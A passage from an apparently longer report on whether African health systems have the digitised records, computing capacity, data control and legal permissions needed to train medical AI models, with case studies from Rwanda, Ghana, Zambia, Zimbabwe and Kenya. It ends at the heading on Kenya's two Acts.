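Somebody has to enter her visit into a computer. If the nurse writes on a card, a clerk must later decipher the handwriting and type it in, and anything the nurse left off the card is lost. Paper is still the usual way to keep clinical records where resources are short, according to *Unleashing potential*, a review of Africa's readiness for health data science by Panji, Ras and colleagues (2026). In Rwanda, community health workers' paper registers captured only 5% of the relevant data, according to The New Times' *What to know about Rwanda's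 new AI lab for healthcare delivery*. Computers also need electricity, and in Zambia, which depends on hydropower, droughts have led to planned power cuts of 17 hours.

The health centre, hospital and laboratory also need to know that they saw the same woman, which is the purpose of a unique patient number. Without one, staff match patients by name and birth date. Names have several spellings and some people don't know their exact birth date, so one woman can become two patients. This is a particular problem in machine learning, because her X-rays can end up in both the training set and the test set, and the model may then score well because it was trained on X-rays of the same woman. Rwanda links its patient records to the national identity register and to health insurers. The Ministry of Health's *Key Statistics* puts the record system's integration with these and other national platforms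 at 90%.

The records then need common codes and formats. One clinic may write "TB", another "PTB" and a third "Koch's", an old name for tuberculosis. A program will treat these as three illnesses until someone maps them to a shared code. African research networks are starting to use OMOP, a standard set of tables and medical codes that lets researchers run the same analysis at many hospitals. With paper records, the clerk has to choose the code, sometimes by guessing what the nurse meant.

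A program can then link the X-ray to the sputum result if the two systems can exchange data. Otherwise, the researchers have thousands of X-rays but can't tell which patients had tuberculosis. *Health Data Ecosystem Mapping* (Sarpong-Nyamekye, Matus and colleagues, 2023) found that regional health managers in Ghana asked for data exchange between systems more than any other improvement. In Zimbabwe, Global Fund auditors found that patients' electronic records were not connected to the system that tracks medicines.

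Researchers should remove identifying details only after linking a patient's files, because the patient number that links them also identifies the patient. They then replace the number with a random code, delete the name and address, and check that the name isn't printed in the corner of an X-ray. Scanned paper takes longer to clean because a name can appear anywhere on the page. In a small district, a rare diagnosis together with an age and a village may still identify someone.

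The laboratory result gives this dataset a good label. Many records contain only a diagnosis made without a test, and a model trained on those learns to repeat the clinician's guesses. For tasks with no laboratory test, such as outlining a tumour, specialists must label each image. If two radiologists each spent two minutes per image on 5,000 X-rays, the work would take about 330 hours in total, not counting the time a third radiologist would need to settle their disagreements.

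Documentation shows which clinics and machines the images came from, how the team labelled them and which patients are missing. Later users need it to spot problems such as the age gap between the patients and healthy volunteers in the Nigerian dementia scans. Panji and colleagues report that most research projects in poorly resourced settings lack the money or skills to check, correct and describe their data.

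Finally, the researchers need permission. The woman came for treatment and may never have agreed to anything else. Some African genetics projects attach a standard code to each dataset for what participants consented to, so a committee can quickly decide whether a new use is allowed. If nobody recorded consent, the committee has to refuse, find a legal exception or go back to the patients, which is hardly possible with ten-year-old paper files.

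Losses at these steps multiply. Suppose a hospital has digital copies of 70% of its X-rays, can match 80% of those to a laboratory result, finds 80% of the matched ones clear enough to use and has permission to use 70% of the remainder. Out of 10,000 X-rays, about 3,100 would be usable. The missing patients also differ from the rest, because clinics without power or internet tend to serve poor, rural people. A national dataset built only from existing electronic records would mostly describe people in towns, and a model trained on it might fail in the countryside for the same reasons that foreign models sometimes fail in Africa.

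### DHIS2, and why totals are not enough

The software behind Zambia's 90% is DHIS2, a free program for collecting and displaying health data. The HISP Centre at the University of Oslo develops it. According to the centre's *HISP Strategy 2026-2028*, more than 75 countries, with a combined population of 3.2 billion, use DHIS2 as their national system of record.

Each number in DHIS2 has at least three labels, for what it counts, where and when. DHIS2's *About data dimensions* uses the example of measles doses given at Gerehun community health centre in December 2014. A health worker can produce a total like this by counting marks in a paper register at the end of the month. DHIS2's *Health Data Toolkit* supports this method as well as totals from electronic records. A clinic can therefore be part of a national digital system even if all its patient files are on paper.

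Such totals can't train a diagnostic model. Suppose a clinic reports that 200 people came in with a cough in March and 15 had tuberculosis. The report contains no X-rays and doesn't identify the 15, so an X-ray model would have nothing to learn from. Totals can also mislead about individuals. If a ministry sends most of its bed nets to the districts with the most malaria, a model trained on district totals could wrongly predict that having a net raises a person's risk of malaria.

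A ministry can still use aggregate data in AI that forecasts next month's malaria cases or drug orders. The data can also give a rough estimate of how common a disease is, although reported cases leave out people whom no clinic has diagnosed. Clinics need such an estimate to set the threshold of an imported program.

DHIS2 can also hold records of individuals through a component called Tracker, which the DHIS2 project describes as widely used for patient data. Vaccination registries in Rwanda and Ghana run on Tracker. Records like these could train a model to predict which children will miss their next dose, but they would be of little use for training one to read X-rays.

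### How many clinics have electronic records

SmartCare, Zambia's electronic record system, runs in 877 of the country's 3,540 health facilities, and 883 facilities have internet access. These numbers are so close that a lack of internet access may well be limiting the system's spread, though the Global Fund doesn't say whether they count the same facilities.

Zimbabwe seems further ahead. The Global Fund's *Zimbabwe Digital Health Case Study* reports that its system, Impilo, is in 1,254 of a planned 1,900 facilities. But according to The Herald's *Impilo deployed to 1 200 public health centres*, only about 60% of the 1,254 were fully operational at the time, or about 750 sites and 40% of the planned total. The rest were in transition. An official told the newspaper that the government wanted every facility covered by the end of 2025.

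Ethiopia is at an earlier stage. In 2025 its health ministry announced electronic record systems in 130 institutions, according to allAfrica's *Ministry of Health Launches Electronic Medical Information Systems in 130 Health Institutions*. The ministry's *Fact Sheets* (2025) list 404 hospitals and 3,907 health centres, so 130 would be about 3% of them, even without the 15,531 smaller health posts. The ministry aims to digitise more than 80% of government hospitals and clinics by 2030, according to AT News' *Ethiopia Launches Comprehensive Plan to Digitise Healthcare System and Boost Medical Tourism*. South Africa, which has some of the continent's best data infrastructure, had still not fully introduced its national record system in 2025, according to the Global Fund's *South Africa Digital Health Case Study*.

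These counts show where ministries have installed software, but not how many patients have complete records, since they would include a clinic that enters only one visit in three.

### What research institutions have

Data Science Without Borders is a three-year project funded by the British health charity Wellcome. It began in February 2024 and works with a public health institute in Senegal (IRESSEF), a medical research institute in Ethiopia (AHRI) and Douala General Hospital in Cameroon. In September and October 2024, Kiragga, Iddi and colleagues surveyed staff about the resources each institution had (*Data science without borders*, 2025).

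| | IRESSEF, Senegal | AHRI, Ethiopia | Douala General Hospital, Cameroon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of dataset held, out of 16 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Server memory | 8 GB | 512 GB | 32 GB |
| Processor cores | 2 | 64 | 2 |
| Storage | 100 TB | 100 TB | 1 TB |
| Internet outages a month | About 5 | About 5 | Fewer than 4 |
| Server can support the project's work | No | Yes | Yes |

IRESSEF has plenty of storage but little computing power. Its disks could hold ten million chest X-rays of ten megabytes each, but its server has less memory than many laptops. It also had the widest range of data, including genomes and pregnancy records. To analyse this data, its staff need a better computer rather than more disks.

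Routine service records were the only kind of data all three institutions held. Kiragga and colleagues counted types of dataset but did not measure how many patients each one covered or how complete it was. They warn that poor quality may limit how the data can be used, and mention duplicate patient records and inconsistent laboratory reports as common problems in HIV and tuberculosis programmes.

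All three institutions restrict outsiders' access to their data, requiring an agreement, the approval of a principal investigator or the hospital's permission. The two research institutes could export at least some data as spreadsheets, but the Douala hospital used a mixture of paper and electronic sources, had three data staff and could exchange little data with other systems. Kiragga and colleagues conclude that data without rules for access are "close to useless". Their project therefore began with rules and urgently needed equipment, to be followed by training, then more advanced analysis, and finally a system for analysing data across the three sites.

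The project had chosen all three institutions as partners, and their own staff assessed them. Two are research institutes, which probably have better data and computers than an ordinary district hospital.

Panji and colleagues found similar problems across Africa, where much health data remains scattered between institutions and inconsistently labelled, with no continental plan for common codes and quality checks. Of the 128 data repositories with CoreTrustSeal, an international certificate of reliability, three are in Africa. Research funders often encourage African projects to deposit data in archives such as the European Genome-phenome Archive, which have the equipment and experience to preserve it. Some African data is therefore stored abroad because there is no suitable local archive.

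The review also describes a survey of researchers' access to powerful computers, with 36 complete responses. Most respondents used a machine at their own institution, and none used a commercial cloud. They complained of slow internet, power cuts, full disks and a shortage of people with the skills to analyse large datasets. The sample is too small to represent the continent, but it gives some reason to doubt that African science runs on American servers.

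### Rwanda's National Health Intelligence Center

Rwanda has gone furthest towards the kind of national database that P056 wanted. Its National Health Intelligence Center opened in Kigali in April 2025 and brings together data from DHIS2, electronic patient records, ambulances, medicine stocks, staffing, insurance claims, surveys, and birth and death registration. Software copies the raw data, converts them to standard formats, checks them and stores them in a data warehouse. Officials see charts and maps drawn from the warehouse. The Ministry of Health's *New Health Intelligence Center to drive real-time, evidence-based decisions* (2025) lists these sources and stages.

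Most health facilities in Rwanda now have electronic records. The Global Fund's *Rwanda Digital Health Case Study* (2026) estimated in January that about 60% of them had eBuzima, the main system for facilities. In July, Eric Remera, the center's director, said in a conference talk, *AI, compute, and power* (Remera, 2026), that 78% had some kind of electronic record system. More than 54,000 community health workers also have smartphones with a patient record system, according to allAfrica's *How Digital Health Is Helping Reduce Maternal Deaths* (2026).

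The clearest gain so far is speed. Facility managers used to spend two or three days at the end of each month writing down figures for the ministry, and it took two months to turn data from the various systems into something national officials could act on. Now the records can come in directly, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *How Rwanda Is Using Data to Deliver Better Health Care* (2026). The institute advised on the center's design, so it has an interest in the center's success. In *Inside Rwanda's AI-powered health data hub attracting African countries' attention*, Umunota reports that officials said the quality of the stored data had reached 90.1%, but that figure means little unless we know what they measured.

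For data storage, Remera lists a national data centre run with a company called AOS. Remera also counts GPUs and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, as part of the national computing capacity, but doesn't specify which data or programs, if any, run on AWS.

Remera describes three AI projects. The first, with the Gates Foundation and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, helps officials and district staff analyse data, for example to notice sooner which HIV patients are dropping out of care. The second, under the Gates Foundation's Horizon 1000 programme, gives primary care clinic staff advice based on national guidelines. The third is a pilot tool, built with Rwanda's online government service, Irembo, that helps patients judge their symptoms and find care. Rwanda also uses AI to read chest X-rays for tuberculosis and to recognise mpox sores in phone photographs, but the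 Global Fund doesn't connect either tool to the center's data.

None of these accounts describes a diagnostic model trained on the center's records. In July 2026, Umunota called the center "AI-powered", but the Tony Blair Institute still listed using AI to get more from the data as a next step. The ministry's list of source systems includes no archive of scans, so a team that wanted to train an X-ray model would have to collect images from hospitals. King Faisal Hospital in Kigali might be a good place to start, because it has combined its imaging, laboratory and clinical systems into one record per patient.

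The center may be more useful for testing AI than for training it. It has set up a committee of technical, clinical and ethics experts to evaluate and certify AI tools with Rwanda's drug regulator. A country with linked patient records can validate tools locally much more cheaply than one that has to collect new data for each test.

### Archives of genomes and scans

In November 2025 Africa CDC launched AGARI, a continental archive of genetic data in which countries decide what to share and on what terms. In May 2026 Nigeria's National Biotechnology Research and Development Agency announced a national genomics repository. It will include a trusted research environment, a secure system where approved researchers can analyse data but not remove it. Singh writes in *Reading a Chest X-ray in Turkana* that neither project comes with GPUs, and expects the Nigerian one to rent them from an American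 or European cloud. Singh runs a firm that advises companies on AI sovereignty, among other things.

AGARI holds the genomes of viruses, bacteria and other pathogens. It can help track an outbreak or a drug-resistant strain, but it can't improve the genetic risk scores that work badly in Uganda, because that requires human DNA linked to health records. The Nigerian repository could help improve these scores if it links genomes to reliable diagnoses and lets researchers analyse them together with data from other countries. Singh's example for imaging is BraTS-Africa, a research collection of brain scans that doesn't include computing infrastructure.

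eLwazi, an older platform, comes closer to joining data and compute. It was built for a network of African health data projects funded by the American government, and it lets researchers find datasets, open analysis tools and run them on selected computers. Panji and colleagues report that it also brings the projects' data managers together once a year to convert their data to common standards. This work is less visible than opening an archive, but a model can't learn from several datasets at once without it. American funding for the network is due to end soon.

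### Data centres or records first?

Spending on data centres could be wasted if most clinics still use paper. The Global Fund partly follows this logic in Zambia, where its current grants pay for solar power and internet at 650 priority facilities, as well as for laptops and data hosting. The World Economic Forum's *From pilots to scale* (2026) attributes Rwanda's centre to years of earlier investment in electricity, internet, health workers and electronic records.

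Zimbabwe's AI strategy, launched in March 2026, promises a national health records dataset that is "50% digitized and curated". But it does not mention Impilo, the country's existing health records system, as Vota (2026) points out in *Zimbabwe AI Strategy Doesn't Mention Existing Health Records*. The Global Fund has spent US$43 million on digital health in Zimbabwe since 2014, and Vota fears that the government will build a second system. The health ministry is also not part of the working group that will write the rules for sharing data. In December 2026, a year after the deadline for Impilo to cover every facility, Vota was still citing 1,254 sites, so either the rollout has stalled or nobody has published a newer count.

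Advocates of national systems can reply that clinics won't digitise for the sake of a future AI model and need a reason to do it now. Rwanda offers some evidence for this. Its electronic vaccination registry and online insurance claims were associated with an 82% drop in health workers' monthly hours of administration, according to research cited in Gavi's *Achieving immunisation impact through strengthened data systems*. The time they spent listing children who had missed a vaccine fell by 93%. In Zimbabwe, the official who spoke to The Herald said the government asked for Impilo everywhere because people had seen how useful it was. In Ethiopia, Abebe (2026) recommends refresher training and more support from managers to improve health workers' attitudes to electronic records.

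This reply supports national software more than national data centres. Health workers in Rwanda saved time because a program made their lists and sent their claims, and it could have done so from a rented server. A shared patient number and a connection to the laboratory would also make each clinic's records more useful to its own staff, but GPUs would not, because staff don't need them to look up a patient's last test result.

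*Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health* (Kakraba, Agyemang and Srivastav, 2026) proposes that global health funders pay for GPU clusters in poorer countries so that local institutions can train models as equal partners. That makes sense for places like IRESSEF, which have data but too little computing power, although the first purchase could be as modest as a gaming computer, which could handle the fetal ultrasound fine-tuning. A clinic in Zambia with no internet and a 17-hour power cut should get solar panels and a working record system first. Rwanda opened its center before every clinic was ready, but most of its facilities had electronic records within about a year of the opening, so its data warehouse had records to store.

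## Does storing data at home give control over them?

Storing data at home gives a country control over the building and perhaps the machines, but the people who run the software can still lock everyone else out. Ghanaian health workers have lost access to national systems twice. In October 2025, many hospitals could not open their patients' records during a dispute between the health ministry and a Ghanaian software company. In October 2026, an American cloud company switched off the country's disease-reporting system over an unpaid bill of about US$64,500. The fourth premise, that home storage brings control, holds only if a country also has several other things, most of which a ministry can obtain without building a data centre.

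### What there is to control

Suppose a hospital in Accra keeps patient records on a server in its basement. The hospital controls the building, but others may control everything else.

| Kind of control | What its holder can do to the others |
|---|---|
| The building | Cut the power, bar the door or remove the machines |
| The servers | Switch them off, erase the disks or copy any data that aren't encrypted |
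| The administrator's access | Read, change or copy every record, and lock out all other users, including the owner of the building |
| The encryption keys | Make the data unreadable to everyone else, including the owner of the disks |
| The source code | Decide what the program does and when it stops working, and refuse to repair it |
| The contract | Demand a handover or compensation in court, which can take years |
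| The law that binds the operator | Order the operator to use any of these powers, sometimes in secret |

An administrator, a user with permission to do everything on a system, often needs only a password and an internet connection, so she may work in another country. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, can read them. A hospital that has a finished program but not its source code, the text that programmers write and edit, can run the program but can't easily repair it or remove a licence check.

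A ministry that builds a data centre controls the building, and the servers if it buys them. It needs separate agreements and its own skilled staff to gain further control over the data.

### Ghana's dispute over LHIMS

The Lightwave Health Information Management System (LHIMS) held patients' notes, prescriptions, test results and insurance claims. Lightwave E-Healthcare Solutions, the company behind it, began with 23 facilities in Ghana's Central Region in 2016. In March 2019 it signed a US$100 million contract with the health ministry to connect 950 facilities. By October 2025 the company had registered 25.7 million patients at 451 sites, according to Daily Guide Network's *Lightwave Clears Air Over Digital Health System Shutdown*.

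Lightwave's contract ran out on 31 December 2024. The company had asked for an extension, but its project manager, Eric Agyei, complained in Adomonline's *Hospitals return to manual records as LHIMS contract stalls* that nobody in the new government had replied for nearly six months. Lightwave says it kept supporting the system through 2025 without pay. In October 2025 the system failed at hospitals across the country.

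Kwabena Mintah Akandoh, the health minister, blamed the company. He told Parliament on 28 October that Lightwave switched the system off whenever it wanted something. He also said "the server doesn't even sit in Ghana. It's far away in India" (Asante, 2025, *Who owns Lightwave E-Health Solutions?*). The next day he said that the company had connected only 450 facilities but received about $77 million, and that the state did not own the software, according to the news site MyJoyOnline. He said the ministry had been willing to sign a maintenance agreement for those 450 facilities.

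Lightwave denied nearly all of this. It said each hospital had its own server, with a backup in the ministry's server room in Accra. Adomonline's *Lightwave E-Healthcare denies hosting Ghana's health data in India* reports that Agyei placed the server room on the first floor. The company said the government owned all the records and that it merely licensed the software. It justified the $77 million by saying it had finished the large hospitals, which cost far more to connect than health centres. According to MyJoyOnline, the company also said the ministry had paid invoices five to 20 months late, when the agreed limit was 36 days, and it asked for arbitration.

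The company said the shutdowns began when facility managers disconnected their own sites to keep Lightwave's staff out. The software then logged users out until the connection returned. The company also acknowledged that links to other services for which it was owed money had recently been disconnected, but said this was unrelated to the shutdowns.

Independent evidence settles little of this. Asante, writing for Fact-Check Ghana, found in the companies register that Lightwave's beneficial owner is Sampson Djaba, who was reportedly born in Ghana. This supports the claim that the company is Ghanaian but doesn't show where its servers were. A Ghanaian Ministry of Health web page that praises LHIMS, *National E-Health Project with Bio-surveillance (Early Warning) System*, describes records as encrypted, copied to several servers and available locally at each facility. That fits the company's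 account of hospital servers, but the page doesn't give the location of the other copies.

The same page includes a promise that internet problems would not interrupt treatment, which is hard to reconcile with the company's explanation that the software logged people out when the connection failed.

Both sides could be partly right if the records were in Accra but some of the people who administered them were in India. Titus Beyuo, an MP who chairs the board of Korle Bu Teaching Hospital, complained that the system depended on technical staff in India, according to Insight Ghana's *System Failure at Lightwave Platform Exposes Vulnerabilities in Ghana's Digital Health Infrastructure*, though he, like the minister, belongs to the governing party. Ghana's Data Protection Commission opened an investigation in late October 2025 into how the company had stored, processed and accessed patient data,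 according to MyJoyOnline. Logs of who signed in, and from where, would be better evidence than either side's statements.

### What hospitals lost

Reporters who visited Ejisu, Suntreso and Komfo Anokye hospitals on 24 October found staff recording patients by hand, according to Osei (2025). Some hospitals made patients with valid national insurance pay cash, according to *Gov't sets four-week timeline to restore digital health records after NHIS shutdown* (Mohammed, 2025).

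Elliot Koranteng, a kidney specialist at Komfo Anokye, told MyJoyOnline that his clinic could not access records going back to 2020. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Without the records, Koranteng could not tell whether a patient's level of 200 had fallen from 300, which would mean the kidneys were recovering, or risen from 100, which would mean they were failing. He sent some patients home and asked others to recall which medicines they were taking. He also warned that research relying on the records would suffer.

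A medical AI model that predicts kidney failure has to learn from the same series of results that Koranteng could not see. Researchers from Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology and their colleagues later wrote in The Lancet that health workers were still typing large amounts of patient data into the replacement system, as Debrah reports. Copying errors will carry over into any dataset built from those records.

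### Why the server's location matters less than it seems

If the server was in India, as the minister said, moving it to Accra would have let the ministry guard the machine. But Lightwave would still have had the administrator's password and the source code, so it could have locked users out from anywhere with an internet connection.

If Lightwave was right, the records were always in Ghana, in hospitals and the ministry's own building. A Ghanaian company managed them, and they belonged by law to the state, yet doctors in Kumasi still couldn't open them. This version is stronger evidence against the fourth premise, because Ghana would have had everything that advocates of local storage ask for.

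In Graphic Online's *GHIMS vs LHIMS*, a health policy consultant says the central problem is Lightwave's refusal to hand over administrative access. The consultant recommends requiring all critical health data to stay in Ghana on state-controlled infrastructure. State control might have helped, but if Lightwave's account is true, its system already kept the data in Ghana, so the location requirement would not have.

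When the contract ended, the ministry needed its own administrator account, a complete copy of the records in a format that other software could read, and permission to keep running the program while it found a replacement. The minister's complaint that the state did not own the software suggests that the ministry lacked at least that permission. Victoria Bright, a Ghanaian lawyer, told MyJoyOnline that a good agreement would have contained detailed terms on sensitive data, and that with the right measures "there shouldn't be any problems".

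### The state-owned replacement

On 29 October 2025 Akandoh announced the Ghana Health Information Management System (GHIMS), which the government describes as state-owned. He planned to finish the rollout in four weeks, starting with teaching and regional hospitals. According to MyJoyOnline, the Ghana Health Service, which runs most public clinics, made GHIMS the only system that public and mission facilities could use for patient records, billing and insurance claims.

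The two sides were soon arguing about whether GHIMS worked. In mid-November the minister toured Cape Coast Teaching Hospital and said it was actively using the system. *Cape Coast Teaching Hospital not actively using GHIMS; Health Minister's claim false* (Agbove, 2025) reported that, according to doctors and nurses there, no department was using it. The hospital replied that several were, including child health and the specialist pharmacy, according to MyJoyOnline. *CCTH rejects Fact-Check report, says GHIMS fully deployed in key units* (Acquah, 2025) reported that the hospital also complained that the fact-checkers had never contacted it. The staff spoke anonymously and the hospital was defending its minister, so perhaps a few clinics had started using GHIMS while most wards had not.

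In November 2026, the minister told Parliament that the new system had worked for the past year and that the state fully owned its data. The leader of the opposition, Alexander Afenyo-Markin, said that some hospitals had gone back to paper folders. Both statements appear in The New Statesman's *Health Minister addresses vendor failure and data management reforms* (2026), which openly supports the minister. The ministry plans to link GHIMS to the national system for public health reporting.

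According to the same article, a new vendor supplies GHIMS. So "state-owned" still leaves practical questions open, such as who holds the top administrator account and whether ministry staff could run the system if the vendor left. The government's assurance that the state owns the data, which Lightwave had also given about LHIMS, does not resolve them.

### A $64,500 bill

On 29 October 2026, exactly a year after the launch of GHIMS, the American company Akamai suspended ten servers that it rented to the Ghana Health Service over an unpaid bill of US$64,510.95. The systems that stopped included DHIMS2, which is Ghana's version of the DHIS2 reporting software, the trackers for HIV and tuberculosis patients, and the national malaria data repository. Health facilities went back to reporting on paper, according to a statement by the parliamentary opposition summarised in the Ghanaian Times'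 *Minority in parliament demands answers over shutdown* (2026).

The ministry's spokesman, Tony Goodman, said that the project was under investigation and that the Ghana Health Service needed special permission to pay anything on it. The minister then ordered the service to find the money, and Akamai restored the system after roughly nine days. Goodman told Ansah (2026, *DHIMS2 Restored After Ministry Resolves Hosting Payment Delay*) that GHIMS and the ministry's national data repository kept running throughout.

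Unlike in the first case, nobody disputes the important facts here. Ghana owned the data. The software is free, so no vendor could withdraw a licence. The health service said that it had encrypted backups and had lost nothing. It could in principle have used those backups to start DHIMS2 on another company's machines within days, but only with staff who had practised doing so and a second host ready to receive the data.

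Advocates of local storage could reasonably count this as evidence for their side, since an American company could not have shut off the servers if the state had owned them. But a state-owned data centre also has to pay for electricity, spare parts and salaries, and a ministry that can't pay a cloud company during an investigation may not be able to pay an electricity company either. The opposition asked for an audit of all hosting arrangements and a review of the Akamai contract, with termination if the facts justified it, according to *Minority demands probe into Akamai shutdown of digital health systems* (2026). The audit is the better idea, because Ghana has now had two outages under two very different hosts, and both followed a disagreement about money.

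### Who owns Kenya's health insurance system

Kenya's Social Health Authority replaced the country's old hospital insurance fund in 2024. It registers patients and pays hospitals through a system that costs about 104.8 billion shillings (roughly US$800 million) over ten years. Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, supplies the system in a consortium with two smaller firms, Apeiro and Konvergenz.

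In her report on the 2023/24 financial year, Kenya's Auditor-General, Nancy Gathungu, found that the consortium, not the state, owned the system and its intellectual property. She also found that the contract barred the government from developing a competing system, and that the ministry had chosen the consortium without open competition.

Kenya's Digital Health Act treats health data as a national asset, so the state can own all the records in the system without owning the software that opens them. Ghana was in a similar position, according to Lightwave. The ban on a competitor is more worrying than the fact that the state doesn't own the software. Many governments rent software, and they can press the supplier for better terms because they might replace it. Kenya gave up much of that bargaining power when it agreed to the ban.

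### The African Union's headquarters

China paid for and built the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in 2012, and Chinese companies installed its computer network. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that data traffic in the building had peaked every night between midnight and 2 a.m., when almost nobody was at work. Unnamed African Union staff told the newspaper that the servers had been copying their contents to Shanghai for five years, until technicians noticed in January 2017.

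China's ambassador to the African Union called Le Monde's report absurd, and the head of the African Union Commission, Moussa Faki Mahamat, also rejected it. The story is plausible, because anyone who configures a network can set it to send copies elsewhere. But outsiders can't check it, because Le Monde's sources were anonymous and nobody has published the network logs.

Le Monde reported that the African Union responded by buying its own servers, turning down a Chinese offer to configure them and beginning to encrypt its communications. The data had been on African soil in the African Union's own building from the start, and these measures changed who held the administrator's access and the keys.

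### How American law reaches data abroad

Akamai, Amazon, Google and Microsoft must obey American courts, wherever their servers are. In 2013 Microsoft refused to give American investigators emails that it stored in Ireland, arguing that an American warrant did not apply to data held abroad. Congress settled the dispute in March 2018 with the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, which requires a provider that receives a valid order to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States.

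If a Kenyan hospital rents servers in Cape Town from an American company, and the FBI suspects one of the hospital's managers of fraud, an American judge can issue a warrant for the hospital's account. Agents serve the warrant on the company in the United States, and the company's engineers copy the files from Cape Town. No Kenyan or South African court has to approve, and the judge may forbid the company to tell the hospital.

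The law is a tool for criminal investigations, so it does not let officials collect a nation's health records in bulk. To read the contents of an account, they generally need a judge to agree that it probably holds evidence of a crime. Justice Department guidance also tells prosecutors to approach an organisation directly, where practical, before going to its cloud provider. However, American intelligence agencies have separate powers to compel providers.

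A provider can also challenge an order. The CLOUD Act gives it a specific right to do so if the customer is a foreigner living in a country that has signed an agreement with the United States under the Act, and the order would break that country's law. Britain and Australia were the first to sign. If Kenya had no such agreement, the provider could still ask an American judge to weigh Kenya's interests under older, vaguer principles.

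The risk of an American warrant for an African hospital's data is therefore real but probably small. Amazon said in 2025 that, since it began counting in 2020, it had not disclosed to the American government any content that businesses or governments stored outside the United States. This is the company's own figure, but it suggests hospital databases are an unusual target. Most health ministries are more likely to have trouble because of an unpaid bill than because of a warrant.

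### Local regions and customer-held keys

Cloud companies respond to worries about foreign hosting by offering local regions, which are groups of data centres in or near the customer's country. A region in South Africa helps a South African hospital comply with a data residency rule, and the hospital's programs respond faster. But the same company runs the machines, so the CLOUD Act still applies. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, testified under oath to the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. He said no such transfer had happened.

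Encryption can give more control over data than storing them at home does, depending on who holds the key. By default, the cloud company encrypts the disks and keeps the keys. This protects against disk theft, but the company can still read the data. Some services let customers create and delete keys inside the company's key system, which gives them more control, but they must still trust the company's machines.

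With customer-held keys in the strict sense, the key stays on equipment the customer controls. If a hospital in Kumasi encrypts its records this way before uploading them, the cloud company stores only scrambled text. The company could then hand over only scrambled text in response to a warrant, because the CLOUD Act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt their customers' data.

This works well for backups and archives but less well for a live record system, because a server has to decrypt a record before it can search it, update it or feed it to an AI model. During that time, the data are readable in the memory of a machine that the cloud company runs. Some newer processors reduce this exposure by keeping memory encrypted while they work on it, but the customer then has to trust the chip maker.

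A hospital that loses its only encryption key also loses its records. Nor can a key keep a server running. Ghana's backups were encrypted in 2026, but Akamai could still suspend the servers. Encryption doesn't settle arguments about ownership either. *Electronic medical records in low-resource settings*, a 2026 review, notes that Kenya's cloud-based HIV records raised questions about their ownership and control even when they were encrypted.

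### Ownership or the ability to leave

Critics of foreign technology companies think that foreign-owned data centres in Africa would still leave African countries dependent on those companies. Michael Kwet argues in *Digital Colonialism* (2019), which takes South Africa as its main case, that American companies dominate poorer countries by controlling the software, hardware and networks on which everything else runs. On this view, a data centre in Nairobi owned by a Seattle company resembles a foreign-owned mine, because the profits go abroad and the important decisions are made there.

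The dependence may also grow with time. Every program a ministry builds on one company's special tools makes leaving more expensive, and a local data centre can make politicians think they have solved the problem. The Oxford research on Kenyan sovereignty projects is consistent with this, as it found continued reliance on foreign infrastructure and capital.

A foreign government can exploit that dependence. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never cut off its services to the court. Whatever happened, sanctions law can force an American company to drop a customer, and no contract clause would prevent it.

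The opposing view is that contract terms and the ability to switch suppliers matter more than the owner's nationality. Yaw Ofori-Adjei, a doctor at Korle Bu, makes the best case for this view, drawing on Ghana's experience. In *Beyond a single system*, Ofori-Adjei (2025) calls it a misconception to equate digital sovereignty with state-owned software. He wants the ministry to require every record system to use common standards such as FHIR, a shared format for exchanging health records, and then let accredited companies compete. He compares this to mobile money, where regulators set the rules for moving payments between companies rather than building their own banks. If every hospital's records were in the same format, a ministry could dismiss one supplier and load the data into another's program.

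Lightwave's ownership supports Ofori-Adjei's argument, since a Ghanaian company left Ghana's hospitals as stranded as a foreign one could have. His praise for Kenya as a country that sets standards and lets vendors compete fits badly with the Auditor-General's findings about a single consortium and a ban on rivals, because standards don't help a ministry that has signed away its right to use them.

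Contracts also have weaknesses. A health ministry that rents a few servers will usually have to accept a large cloud provider's standard terms, and a lawsuit can't restore a clinic's access to its files within days. Lightwave and the ministry had a contract for years, but it offered no protection once it had expired. Leaving a provider also requires another place to store the data, which is an argument for having at least some data centres in Africa, whoever owns them.

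Even so, a ministry with limited money should first pay for the ability to switch providers. It can insist on holding the top administrator account, keeping use of the software for several months after a contract ends, and receiving written warning before any suspension. It can also keep a second copy of the records with a different host and have its own staff practise restoring the system from it once a year. These measures would cost far less than a data centre, and they would have shortened both of Ghana's outages. Owning the machines is worth the higher price mainly when a government has reason to fear sanctions or spying by the country whose companies it would otherwise use, and only if its own staff can run them.

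## What African laws say about where health data may go

Kenya's Digital Health Act of 2023 allows personal health information to go to people outside the country only for health tourism, meaning travel abroad for treatment. Read literally, the Act would stop a Nairobi hospital from sending X-rays to a rented computer in Ireland to train a model. Ghana's data protection law sets no general limit on sending records abroad. Most African laws fall between these two and allow transfers on conditions. These laws matter to the fourth premise, that storage at home brings control, because a law can bind every supplier, not just the one that signed a contract.

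### Four kinds of rule

Suppose a hospital has 5,000 labelled chest X-rays and wants to train a tuberculosis model on rented GPUs in Ireland. Its country may have one or more of the following rules.

| Rule | What the hospital must do | Can it train in Ireland? |
|---|---|---|
| Store only at home | Keep and process the records inside the country | No. It needs GPUs at home |
| Keep a copy at home | Keep a working copy inside the country | Yes, with a second copy |
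| Transfer with permission | Get the agreement of the regulator, the patients or both | Yes, if they agree |
| Transfer to countries with adequate protection | Show that the destination protects personal data about as well as the home country does | Probably |

Ireland would probably pass the adequacy test because it applies the European Union's strict data protection law, which influenced many African laws. It is harder to say whether the United States would pass, because its privacy rules vary by state and industry.

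These rules generally don't cover data that can no longer identify anyone, so the hospital might send its X-rays after removing the names and patient numbers. DNA is much harder to anonymize, because a genome identifies a person about as well as a fingerprint does. Transfer rules therefore most restrict work on genetic risk scores, which is the task that most needs African data.

### Kenya's two Acts

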